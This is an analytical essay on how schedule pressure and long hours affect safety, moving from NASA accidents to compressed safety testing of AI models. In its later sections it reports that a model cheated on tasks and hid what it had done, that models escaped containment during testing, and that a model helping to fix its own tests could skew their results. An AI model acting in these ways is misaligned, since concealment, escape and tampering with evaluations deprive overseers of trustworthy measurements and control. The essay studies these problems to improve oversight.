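The Navy also had decades to learn from accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites Navy figures of 776 aircraft lost in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew, and better equipment, such as the angled flight deck, explains some of the improvement. But people also learned from crashes, and Rochlin and his colleagues called the Navy's written procedures a "book of historical errors". Labs can learn from small failures in the same way, but they can't rely on this for an accident that leaves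 no second chance.

The researchers also deliberately studied organisations that "appear to succeed", which invites the same survivorship bias as collecting stories about successful startups. Crews that have frequent accidents may train constantly and check each other's work too.

The success may not even extend to the whole ship. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, points out that the original studies covered units within larger organisations, such as flight operations, which weren't necessarily representative of the rest. The Enterprise had an excellent landing record but ran aground on a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and his colleagues thought the Navy may have contributed by combining two exercises, usually run separately, into a single difficult one. The carriers show that a fast organisation can be reliable, but they don't show how often fast organisations are.

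### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

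Investigators for the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, analysed 41,105 weekly timecard records from Thiokol and Lockheed, two contractors at the launch site. Managers there had described 20% overtime as equal to a 48-hour week, but that average included people who worked no overtime. Over 14 weeks, 1,013 of the 2,451 Lockheed workers sampled exceeded the company's limit of 20 hours' overtime a week at least once. One team leader worked 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in successive weeks, and an electrician worked 50 night shifts in a row.

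A Lockheed manager told the investigators that most overtime was voluntary and that tired people weren't "bashful" about it. He and a senior NASA official agreed that nobody monitored overtime for safety. This should worry AI labs that defend long hours as voluntary, because people who volunteer for extra shifts get just as tired as people ordered to work them.

Fatigue did contribute to a near miss three weeks before the disaster. On 6 January, operators preparing another shuttle misread an error message and accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from its fuel tank. They were eleven hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row. Nobody realised what had happened until a low temperature reading stopped the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off. Lockheed's investigation found that fatigue was a major factor, along with a poorly designed display, inadequate training, poor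 communication and too few staff.

But the commission concluded that work at the launch site played no part in the loss of Challenger, so the 90-hour weeks there didn't cause it. It is less clear whether fatigue affected the managers in the teleconference. NASA had called off a launch attempt earlier that day, so some key managers had slept very little the night before, or had been awake and on duty for a long time. The investigators wrote that irregular hours and lack of sleep "may have contributed significantly" to the atmosphere of the meeting, but the commission itself avoided drawing a specific conclusion.

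The commission was much firmer about the silencing of dissent. Its main report called the decision to launch flawed, and found that Thiokol's managers had gone against their own engineers to accommodate a major customer. Better-rested managers might have listened more carefully, but the customer would still have wanted to launch, and earlier flights had survived damage to the O-rings.

### Mars Polar Lander

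NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin built the lander. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for extended periods, and a few people worked 80. People now report similar hours at AI labs.

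Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because the jolt of its legs unfolding registered as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Such false signals are common, but nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore them. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA set up to compare its recent missions, found that engineers could have caught the problem on the ground. They had tested the landing system with the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, so the false signals didn't appear. They later fixed the wiring but didn't repeat the test.

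The JPL Special Review Board attributed the long hours to too little money and too few people. It put more weight on thin staffing than on fatigue, and did not find that a tired engineer had made the fatal mistake. Many key technical areas had only one person, so nobody else knew the work well enough to question it. The board called this lack of contact between peers "a major problem", and said staff had too little time to reflect on the consequences of their daily decisions.

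Adding reviewers wouldn't have been enough to solve this, because reviewers also need time to check the work themselves instead of relying on a summary from the people who did it. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways in which the landing could fail. They identified a false touchdown signal as a possible danger, but they relied on Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing, which left them with no concerns. People had also raised the right questions in earlier reviews, but the project had often accepted the contractor's answers without checking them independently.

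Schedule pressure made the shortage worse. Earth and Mars line up for a launch only about every 26 months, so the project couldn't slip by a few weeks. NASA had also fixed the cost, the rocket and the scientific goals. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team argued that only the safety margin and the risk could still change. It estimated that the project, which also included an orbiter, was underfunded by at least 30%.

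In this case, JPL's managers mostly silenced themselves. They believed that NASA headquarters would refuse any extra money, so they presented the project positively instead of describing the risks. Headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was sound. The team concluded that this misunderstanding directly contributed to the thin margins, and that the thin margins contributed to the failure.

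The team studied three successful missions as well as three failed ones, so selection bias is less of a concern. Mars Pathfinder was also built quickly and cheaply, but it had an experienced manager, enough margin and thorough tests, and it succeeded. Deep Space 1, which tested new technology, started with too little margin, but it succeeded after NASA reduced its goals and delayed its launch by several months. Six missions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a fast project can succeed if its managers can still move the date or drop some of the work. The team's final advice was "If not ready—do not launch", even though missing a launch window could delay a Mars mission by two years.

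The JPL board also recommended that nobody work more than 60 hours a week for over eight weeks without a senior manager's approval. The manager would have to consider the quality of the work as well as the employee's health.

### Columbia

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and punched a hole in its left wing. Columbia broke up when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's organisation and history as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

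A deadline more than a year away had influenced decisions about the foam. NASA had promised an early 2004 launch for Node 2, a section that would complete the core American part of the International Space Station. According to SpaceRef, NASA staff received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the launch. In a briefing also published by SpaceRef, board member Steven Wallace said there is a line between building morale and "another subtle form of pressure".

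In October 2002, foam came off the same part of the tank during another shuttle's launch and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended that managers class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next flight. Managers had given that classification to every earlier foam loss they knew of from that spot, but this time they only asked for a study. They set a deadline that fell after the next launch, then let it slip until after Columbia's flight as well.

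The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the Node 2 date had probably influenced this choice. If the next shuttle had not flown by early December, the station crew would have exceeded their limit of 180 days in orbit, and NASA would have missed its date for Node 2. Managers had formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses, which also gave them a reason not to worry when foam hit Columbia. They refused to request pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. By contrast, when debris hit Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control told the crew to inspect the damage on the second day.

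*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) records that Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the board, said every NASA manager denied there was any schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. So if the head of an AI lab sincerely says that nobody is rushing the safety team, that is weak evidence that nobody is.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure, shrinking budgets and stifled professional disagreement had helped cause the accident, and it recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle's managers. It did not list fatigue as a cause. Managers had about two weeks between the foam strike and re-entry to reconsider, so one late night doesn't explain why they dismissed the danger.

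None of these inquiries found that fatigue had caused the loss of a spacecraft, partly because fatigue is hard to prove. Investigators can recover a broken part or a memo, but they can't measure how alert a manager was in a meeting months earlier. The near miss in January 1986 shows that tired people made dangerous errors in the same programme. Even so, a lab that only shortened its hours would not fix most of the problems the inquiries identified.

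### When a warning sign starts to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, attributed the disaster partly to what she called the "normalisation of deviance". People see something that breaks their own safety rules, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to accept it. Vaughan also wrote most of the Columbia report's chapter on the parallels between the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

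The foam is a clear example. NASA originally required that the tank not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, and engineers took the danger seriously. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and workers had to replace more than 300. The shuttle landed safely, and so did the next ones. Over the years, managers came to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. By late 2002, a slide at a launch review described foam loss as never having been a "Safety of Flight" issue.

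This reasoning is weaker than it feels, though it is tempting because each safe flight is some evidence of safety. The board found that foam had come off that part of the tank on six known flights before Columbia's last one. Suppose that each such loss had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the shuttle. The chance of surviving all six would still be (6/7)⁶, or about 40%. Six safe flights are therefore quite compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly accept.

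Schedule pressure makes managers more likely to read a narrow escape as reassurance, because they want to launch. It can also reverse the burden of proof, so that managers ask worried engineers to show that a flight is dangerous instead of asking for evidence that it is safe. Engineers who have had no time to investigate can't show this, so tight schedules also weaken dissent.

This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Rest doesn't prevent it either, since alert people can also draw the wrong lesson from a run of good luck.

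### Does this happen at AI labs?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that four conditions for the normalization of deviance already exist at AI labs. Competition puts pressure on labs to release models quickly. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are sound. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release. And labs largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, so outsiders provide only a weak check.

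All four are plausible, but the argument is an analogy and uses no data from inside the labs. Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". They cite the resignations of safety researchers and labs' changes to their safety policies, but concede that organisations learning from experience might look much the same. They also note that AI developers are much more aware of such dangers than NASA was before Challenger.

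The carrier researchers chose organisations that had succeeded. The historical cases that Barkett and his colleagues chose have the opposite bias, because all three were disasters: Challenger, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Some warning signs are harmless, and people who rightly learned to ignore them don't become the subject of an inquiry. Barkett and his colleagues accept that their cases can't show how often such drift ends in failure.

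They also cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. It shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that staff had got used to such failures. The company's decision to pause some model development suggests that people there still found the escape alarming. A lab reacting less strongly to its fifth escape than to its first would be better evidence that staff had got used to them.

Labs also have fewer fixed rules to deviate from. NASA had a written requirement about debris, so investigators could later measure how far the agency had departed from it. An AI lab sets many of its own limits and can revise them. If a lab relaxes a limit after a model comes close to it, staff may see this as updating a policy rather than accepting a danger.

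*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with intensity. It lists "permanent and relentless rush work" among the preconditions of disaster and says that these are widespread in the technology industry. But it mostly appeals to what workers there will recognise, and doesn't measure how much rushing raises the risk. It makes a better argument that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander is a good example, since its sensors behaved normally and its software did what the engineers had written. A lab that tests a model alone may miss a danger that appears only when people connect the model to other software.

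Kroll and colleagues also recommend that organisations reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. This would conflict with the culture of many mission-driven teams, where constant criticism can look like a lack of commitment. A lab would have to persuade its staff that a tester who delays a launch is serving the mission, just as a sailor who stops a landing on a carrier is.

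Researchers could test the theory without waiting for a disaster. Barkett and his colleagues suggest comparing the dates of each lab's published safety policy revisions with other events. A lab that is learning would change its policies in response to new evidence about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen its rules when a competitor pulls ahead.

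## What has release pressure done to the testing of AI models?

Reports from 2024 to 2026 suggest that when testing ran late, AI labs often cut it instead of postponing the launch. Labs can postpone because they choose their own launch dates, whereas NASA couldn't move its Mars launches by a few weeks because the dates depended on the positions of the planets.

### How a fixed launch date squeezes the tests

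The final safety tests need a finished model, so they come last and lose time to every earlier delay. Suppose a lab plans 15 days of testing, but training finishes ten days late. If the lab keeps the launch date, the testers have five days, even though nobody has judged that to be enough.

The lost days do more damage than they seem to, because the lab also needs time to repair any serious fault and test the repaired model. If this takes four days, the original plan let the lab fix anything that testers found in the first 11 days. Now it can fix only what they find on the first day. If they find a serious fault later, the lab has to delay the launch, hold back part of the product or release a model with a known fault.

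Longer hours can't make up for lost testing time. To fit fifteen eight-hour days of work into five days, a tester would have to work around the clock. Extra testers can help if they already know the work, but some steps have to be done in order, because a tester often has to read the first answers before deciding what to ask next.

A lab can reduce the time pressure on testing by starting with unfinished versions of a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its February 2026 system card (a lab's report on a new model and how the lab tested it). Its staff tested several snapshots from different points in training and judged the model's dangerous abilities by the highest scores that any snapshot achieved. This is a cautious way to measure what a model can do. It is less reliable for measuring how a model tends to behave, which small changes late in training can alter, as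 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush these tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

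OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had held practice runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

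The fallback plan was a good idea, because managers find it easier to accept a warning when they can act on it and still keep their launch date. But the plan could work only if the testers noticed a problem within the week and somebody had time to work out what it meant. Because of the launch date, the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

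Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Washington Post didn't report any danger that the tests had missed. Even so, a team can complete every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up a strange result. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the preparedness team's representative said of the GPT-4o tests. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company would allow more time in future.

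### From months to days

Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was allowing less time for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been getting just days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the six months allowed for GPT-4, released in 2023, with the days allowed for a new model called o3. A person who was testing for OpenAI at the time called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

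Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had reduced the time testing needed by making it more efficient, partly through automation.

That argument is partly right. Suppose ten of the 15 days in the earlier example went to running tests and five to interpreting the results. If automation made the tests run ten times faster, the whole job would take six days, so a lab could safely plan a much shorter window. But the testers in the example have only five days, and speeding up the tests further would barely help them, because people's work now takes up five of the six days.

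The comparison with GPT-4 may also be a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4 was not necessarily being tested constantly during the six months between its completion and its launch, and people who test a later model can reuse a lot of earlier work. However, reused tests help least with abilities that no earlier model had.

### What outside testers say about time

By 2026 the complaints had spread beyond OpenAI. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached the lab's usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests before the launch.

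Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, attributed the short windows and limited access to the testers' weak position. Labs give outsiders access voluntarily, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who demands another week may not be invited to test the next model.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, ran five tasks in that time, and called its evaluation preliminary. It mainly examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's safety policy or had particular faults in its goals or behaviour.

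METR also had ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR's own tests only supplemented this. The experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander also depended on the builder's description, which misled them, but METR had a better reason to rely on the company. Outsiders can't learn how much AI is speeding up a lab's research just by questioning a model.

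Some outside tests finish well before launch. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. If METR had found something alarming, Anthropic would have had time to respond. The drawback was that METR had tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic could still change the model afterwards.

More days of access wouldn't solve every problem. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a small set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't, because the model did too well. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Somebody has to build these tasks before the testing window opens, and they may be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder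 version of one cybersecurity test would require his team to buy details of unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Frequent launches leave less time for testing. Between 9 June and 9 November 2026, METR published evaluations of at least five new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 one day after publishing its evaluation of Opus 5.5. Even if every lab gives a testing organisation two weeks per model, the organisation also needs time between launches to build better tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

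Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, wants to do much of the testing earlier. He argues that a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or a lab's own tests, before any customer uses it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, which supports his argument. Delays just before a launch would also affect earlier tests less. But earlier tests couldn't fully replace the final ones, because labs keep changing their models until late in the process.

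### When a model debugs its own tests

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and "fix issues under time pressure". The company warned that a model with bad goals could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities.

A model can spoil a test without having bad goals. For example, if a test program crashes whenever a model gives a very long answer, the model might fix this by making the program skip long answers. The crashes would stop and the test would produce a clean score, but it would no longer examine the answers most likely to contain, say, full instructions for a weapon. A tester with a free afternoon might read the change and object, but one with three days left may just be glad that the program works again. Anthropic warned that teams on tight schedules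 may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is slightly circular, since some of the evidence may have come from tests the model had helped to repair. But Anthropic also had outside testers, and its researchers looked for signs inside the model as well as in its answers, so a model hiding such goals would have had to fool all of these checks.

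Three months earlier, OpenAI had told METR, which was evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it wasn't relying on that model for critical safety or evaluation work. METR did not independently verify this. The assurance covered only one model, and Anthropic had volunteered its own disclosure, so the contrast with Anthropic doesn't prove that OpenAI was more careful in general.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail. But in comments quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, he argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. They would also need enough time, or they too might use the newest model to help with testing.

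A lab can reduce the risk in easier ways. It can use an older, well-understood model to repair the tests, and finish as much of the test software as possible before the new model is ready. Staff can also check whether a repair has broken a test by giving it answers they know are dangerous and seeing if it still flags them.

### Has a rushed test missed a danger?

None of these reports identifies a danger that a rushed test missed and a longer one would have caught, which is a serious gap in the case against short testing windows.

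Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of work. If this is right, a test of a few days would probably have missed them. But it is one anonymous person's memory of a much older model, and testers now know to look for many of the things that earlier testers took months to find.

How much harm a short testing window does depends on how testers find faults. If they have a 10% chance each day of finding a particular fault, they have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of finding it in 15 days but only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) in five. Extra days make no difference if a standard test would reveal the fault on the first day, or if nobody thinks to look where it is. Short windows do the most harm when a fault takes patient exploration to find, as new abilities often do.

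The best-known failures of 2026 don't show what release pressure has done to testing. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's containment failed during a test, which is different from a test producing a wrong result. In the August incident at Britain's AISI, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Haste may have contributed to either incident, but the published accounts don't establish that it did.

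There may be evidence of missed dangers that is confidential. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before it was published. METR said their review hadn't changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information.

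A longer test of the same kind might not have settled METR's biggest worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model sometimes cheated and hid what it had done, but took some comfort from this because it meant that OpenAI could detect bad behaviour. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a normal test before release can't show whether a model has learned to avoid detection or actually behaves better, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

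Labs could collect better evidence by continuing to test after launch and publishing the date they found each serious fault. If many faults turned up between the fifth and fifteenth days, five-day testing windows would be hard to defend. OpenAI may already have some of this information for GPT-5.6. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, the company said it had tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release and was still testing them during a preview period.

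Until labs publish such figures, critics will have a good theoretical argument but little direct evidence. It is still reasonable to prefer a longer testing period for a new and unusually capable model, because a lab can recover from a late launch more easily than from some of the dangers it tests for.

### Short windows and long hours

Almost all of these reports describe calendar time, not working hours. Testers who say they had five days may have worked 16 hours a day and finished everything, but been tired enough to miss things that were in front of them. Or they may have worked ordinary days and stayed rested, but dropped half the tests and never looked at some of the risks.

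The Washington Post's account of GPT-4o only hints at how long people worked. Held said the launch had been "stressful for our teams", and the preparedness team's representative called the process intense, but neither gave hours. METR reports its access in business days, so we can't tell whether anyone worked in the evenings. TechSpot reports 90-hour weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic during major development pushes, but not specifically for safety testers.

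Working longer hours doesn't always let testers run more tests. If a lab limits how many questions an outside group can ask its model each day, a tester who reaches the limit at 3 p.m. needs more access or more days to ask more. Staying late might still help them study the answers they already have.

The clearest report of strain among testers concerns AISI. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that some staff there had taken leave or counselling and that they were working to tight schedules. This is more serious evidence than a remark about a stressful launch, because people had to stop working or seek help. But the schedules may not have been the only cause, since these testers study how AI could hurt people, and one of their own tests had just gone wrong.

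Leave also makes the remaining staff busier. If two members of a team of ten are away and the launch date doesn't change, each of the other eight has 25% more to do. A government institute may find it hard to replace absent staff quickly, because the labs compete for the same specialists and can pay more.

AISI may soon get no time at all to test some models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in late September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had included results from AISI's tests of how the model behaves and how well people can monitor it. Losing access would reduce the testers' workload but also remove one of the few checks that labs don't run themselves.

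### Do AI agents save testers time?

AI agents can now write tests, run them overnight and sort the results. This should spare testers a lot of dull work, and it supports OpenAI's claim that testing can be both faster and thorough. But agents also produce more results, which somebody has to interpret.

Imagine a team that used to run 200 tests by hand and found ten suspicious answers. At 15 minutes each, investigating them took two and a half hours. With agents, the team runs 2,000 tests and gets 100 suspicious answers, which take 25 hours to investigate. The tests are much better, but a tester with five working days now needs more than half of them for these answers. The team could save time by having another model sort the answers first, but any mistake the two models shared would go unnoticed.

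METR's evaluations show how important this judgement has become. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding the hidden answers to a task, and METR has to decide how to count those attempts. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used an automated monitor to look for cheating and re-scored the clear cases by hand. The decision made little difference for that model, whose estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success.

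Seven months later, the same decision changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to more than 270 hours, if it counted as success. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a huge margin of error. It didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A computer can run such tests without much help, but researchers had to look closely at what the model had done before they could tell that the scores were unreliable.

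Human judgement also matters more as models outgrow automated tests. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for ruling out that it could do a junior researcher's job, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work, including a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or expected soon. Agents can't save much time here, because people need to work with a new model for a while before they can judge it well.

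Whether agents relieve testers therefore depends on how a lab uses the time they save. If it keeps the 15-day window, testers can spend the free days investigating odd answers and trying things that weren't on the list. If it launches ten days sooner because the tests are faster, testers will have more results to judge and less time to judge them.

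## If powerful AI may arrive soon, should safety researchers work longer hours?

If AI able to endanger the world arrives in three years, safety researchers have only three years to learn how to control it. Many of them conclude that they should work as hard as they can until then. Their case is good for a short burst of well-understood work before a known date, such as a model's launch, but much weaker for years of long weeks, especially in research that nobody yet knows how to do.

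### The case for longer hours

The most obvious argument for longer hours is that a near deadline makes work done now more valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027. There would be little time to train newcomers, so people who already understood the problem would be very hard to replace.

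Growth in the field has a similar effect, because an hour of one person's work will probably matter less when more people can do the same job. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, grew by 10 to 25% a year in the past. If safety research grew by 25% a year, it would have about three times as many people after five years.

Forethought doesn't think short timelines always make work more valuable, though. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if automation came around 2035 than if it came by the end of 2027, mainly because a handful of people would be more likely to seize power if it came earlier. So a researcher has more influence in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50% more there. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced people who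 can start at once. The estimate helps researchers choose which scenario to prepare for, but it doesn't measure whether working a 60th hour each week produces anything.

Safety research also has to keep up with research that makes models more capable. If colleagues are improving a model for 80 hours a week, the people who study its safety may feel that they will fall behind if they work 40. Hours are also one of the few things they control, since they can't double their own budget. But doubling their hours would not double their output. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has estimated that working harder often adds about 25% to output at most. A safety team that is several times too small needs more people, computing power or AI agents.

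One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum urged people working 30 to 40 hours a week to consider trying 60, arguing that extra hours also speed up learning. Suppose a researcher's output per hour grows by 10% a year on a 40-hour week and by 15% on a 60-hour week. After five years, the researcher working 60 hours gets about 25% more done per hour, in addition to working more hours. After one year, the hourly advantage is less than 5%. The learning argument is therefore strongest if powerful AI is many years away, while the argument from urgency is strongest if it is close, so people who use both are partly relying on opposite assumptions.

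The same contributor thought people may worry too much about burnout, because someone at the 99th percentile might achieve over 100 times as much as someone at the 90th. If long hours raised a researcher's chance of reaching the top from 1% to 2%, this could justify a large risk of burnout, at least in terms of benefit to the cause. But the contributor relied mainly on anecdotes about top performers, which are prone to survivorship bias, and conceded that trying 60 hours may be less worthwhile for intellectual research than for running an organisation.

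*Increasing returns to effort are common*, a forum post, also makes the founders' argument that a few people working long hours spend less time coordinating than many people working shorter ones. If everyone gives a two-minute update at each of five weekly meetings, 12 people working 40 hours a week spend a total of 24 hours in these meetings, while eight people working 60 hours spend about 11. That saves 13 of the 480 hours each team works, or under 3%, so a small drop in the quality of the extra hours would cancel it. The saving would be bigger in a large organisation that tried to keep everyone informed about everything.

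### The dispute over 70-hour weeks

People who work on AI safety disagree about how hard to work, including in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post about the emotional cost of fearing AI. One commenter said they worked 50 hours in some weeks and 70 in others, depending on what their projects needed, and took two to four weeks of holiday a year. They thought they would work about as hard if they came to expect powerful AI five years sooner or 15 years later.

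A critic replied that people get "dumb fast after hour 40" and that 70 hours a week is too many to sustain. The critic thought people could get more done by working long hours for about 12 weeks before it backfired. The critic also argued that longer holidays can make up for the lost time. Someone who takes four weeks off instead of two works 48 weeks a year instead of 50, so they need to be just over 4% more productive to get the same amount done.

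Another participant defended working about 70 hours a week as reasonable for someone who feels good doing it. If that person spends nine hours a day sleeping and getting ready for bed, work takes up two-thirds of their waking time. The participant had kept up similar hours for far longer than 12 weeks, and pointed out that more rest is justified only if the improvement in people's work outweighs the work they would have done instead of resting.

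Neither side has good evidence for its preferred number of hours. The munitions workers' output kept rising well past 40 hours a week, which counts against the critic, but it hardly changed beyond 60, which counts against the defender. Bye's review found almost no reliable evidence about office work. The defender's own experience is some evidence, but people can misjudge how well they work under pressure, as Amabile's diary study of creativity found.

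Someone else in the discussion linked to Bye's review and thought personal experience could easily outweigh evidence this weak, but would still bet that a culture of working more than about 60 hours a week makes an organisation less productive, unless the organisation takes special care to hire people who suit it. It makes sense to be warier of long hours as a company's culture than as one person's choice. A researcher who chooses to work 70 hours can stop when it no longer helps, but stopping is much harder if all their colleagues stay until ten.

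Enjoyment may matter more than the number of hours. Lambert writes in Interconnects that training for 20 hours a week as a full-time student can feel easy to someone who loves it. One commenter thought that people burn out when their effort never seems to produce results. If so, safety research may be unusually draining, because people can work on it for years without learning whether they have made anyone safer.

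### Two tests for an emergency

Several people had told Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that runs workshops on clear thinking, that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she proposed two tests for whether this makes sense: how long the emergency will last, and how well people know what to do about it.

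How long a problem will last matters because people often get more done today at the expense of later work, by skipping sleep and exercise, running up debts or calling in favours from friends. If the problem will be over in five hours, it may be sensible to miss a night's sleep. If it will last a year, they will probably achieve more by sleeping normally. *Consider chilling out in 2028* makes a similar point by comparing a burning house with one that is sinking into quicksand over decades. Alarm helps people escape the fire, but it only exhausts those trapped in the sinking house.

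Salamon illustrates the other test with someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. They know exactly what they need, so they may be right to take on mind-numbing overtime. But when nobody knows how to solve a problem, she thinks people should mostly protect their general abilities, such as scientific knowledge, engineering skill, honesty and the ability to work in groups. Any of these might help with whatever the solution turns out to be.

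In 2022, Salamon suspected that most people who were burning themselves out on a particular plan could have contributed at least as much by building general abilities, even if powerful AI arrived within five years. Her conclusion depended more on how little anyone knew about making AI safe than on when the most dangerous period would come. She wouldn't have been surprised if it came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty.

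Safety researchers now understand some parts of their work better. For example, Shah's team at Google DeepMind wants people who can get obvious improvements into the product, and that kind of task is a reasonable candidate for a sprint by Salamon's tests. But researchers still can't reliably tell an honest model from one that has learned to pass their tests, so they have less reason to exhaust themselves on any single method for doing so.

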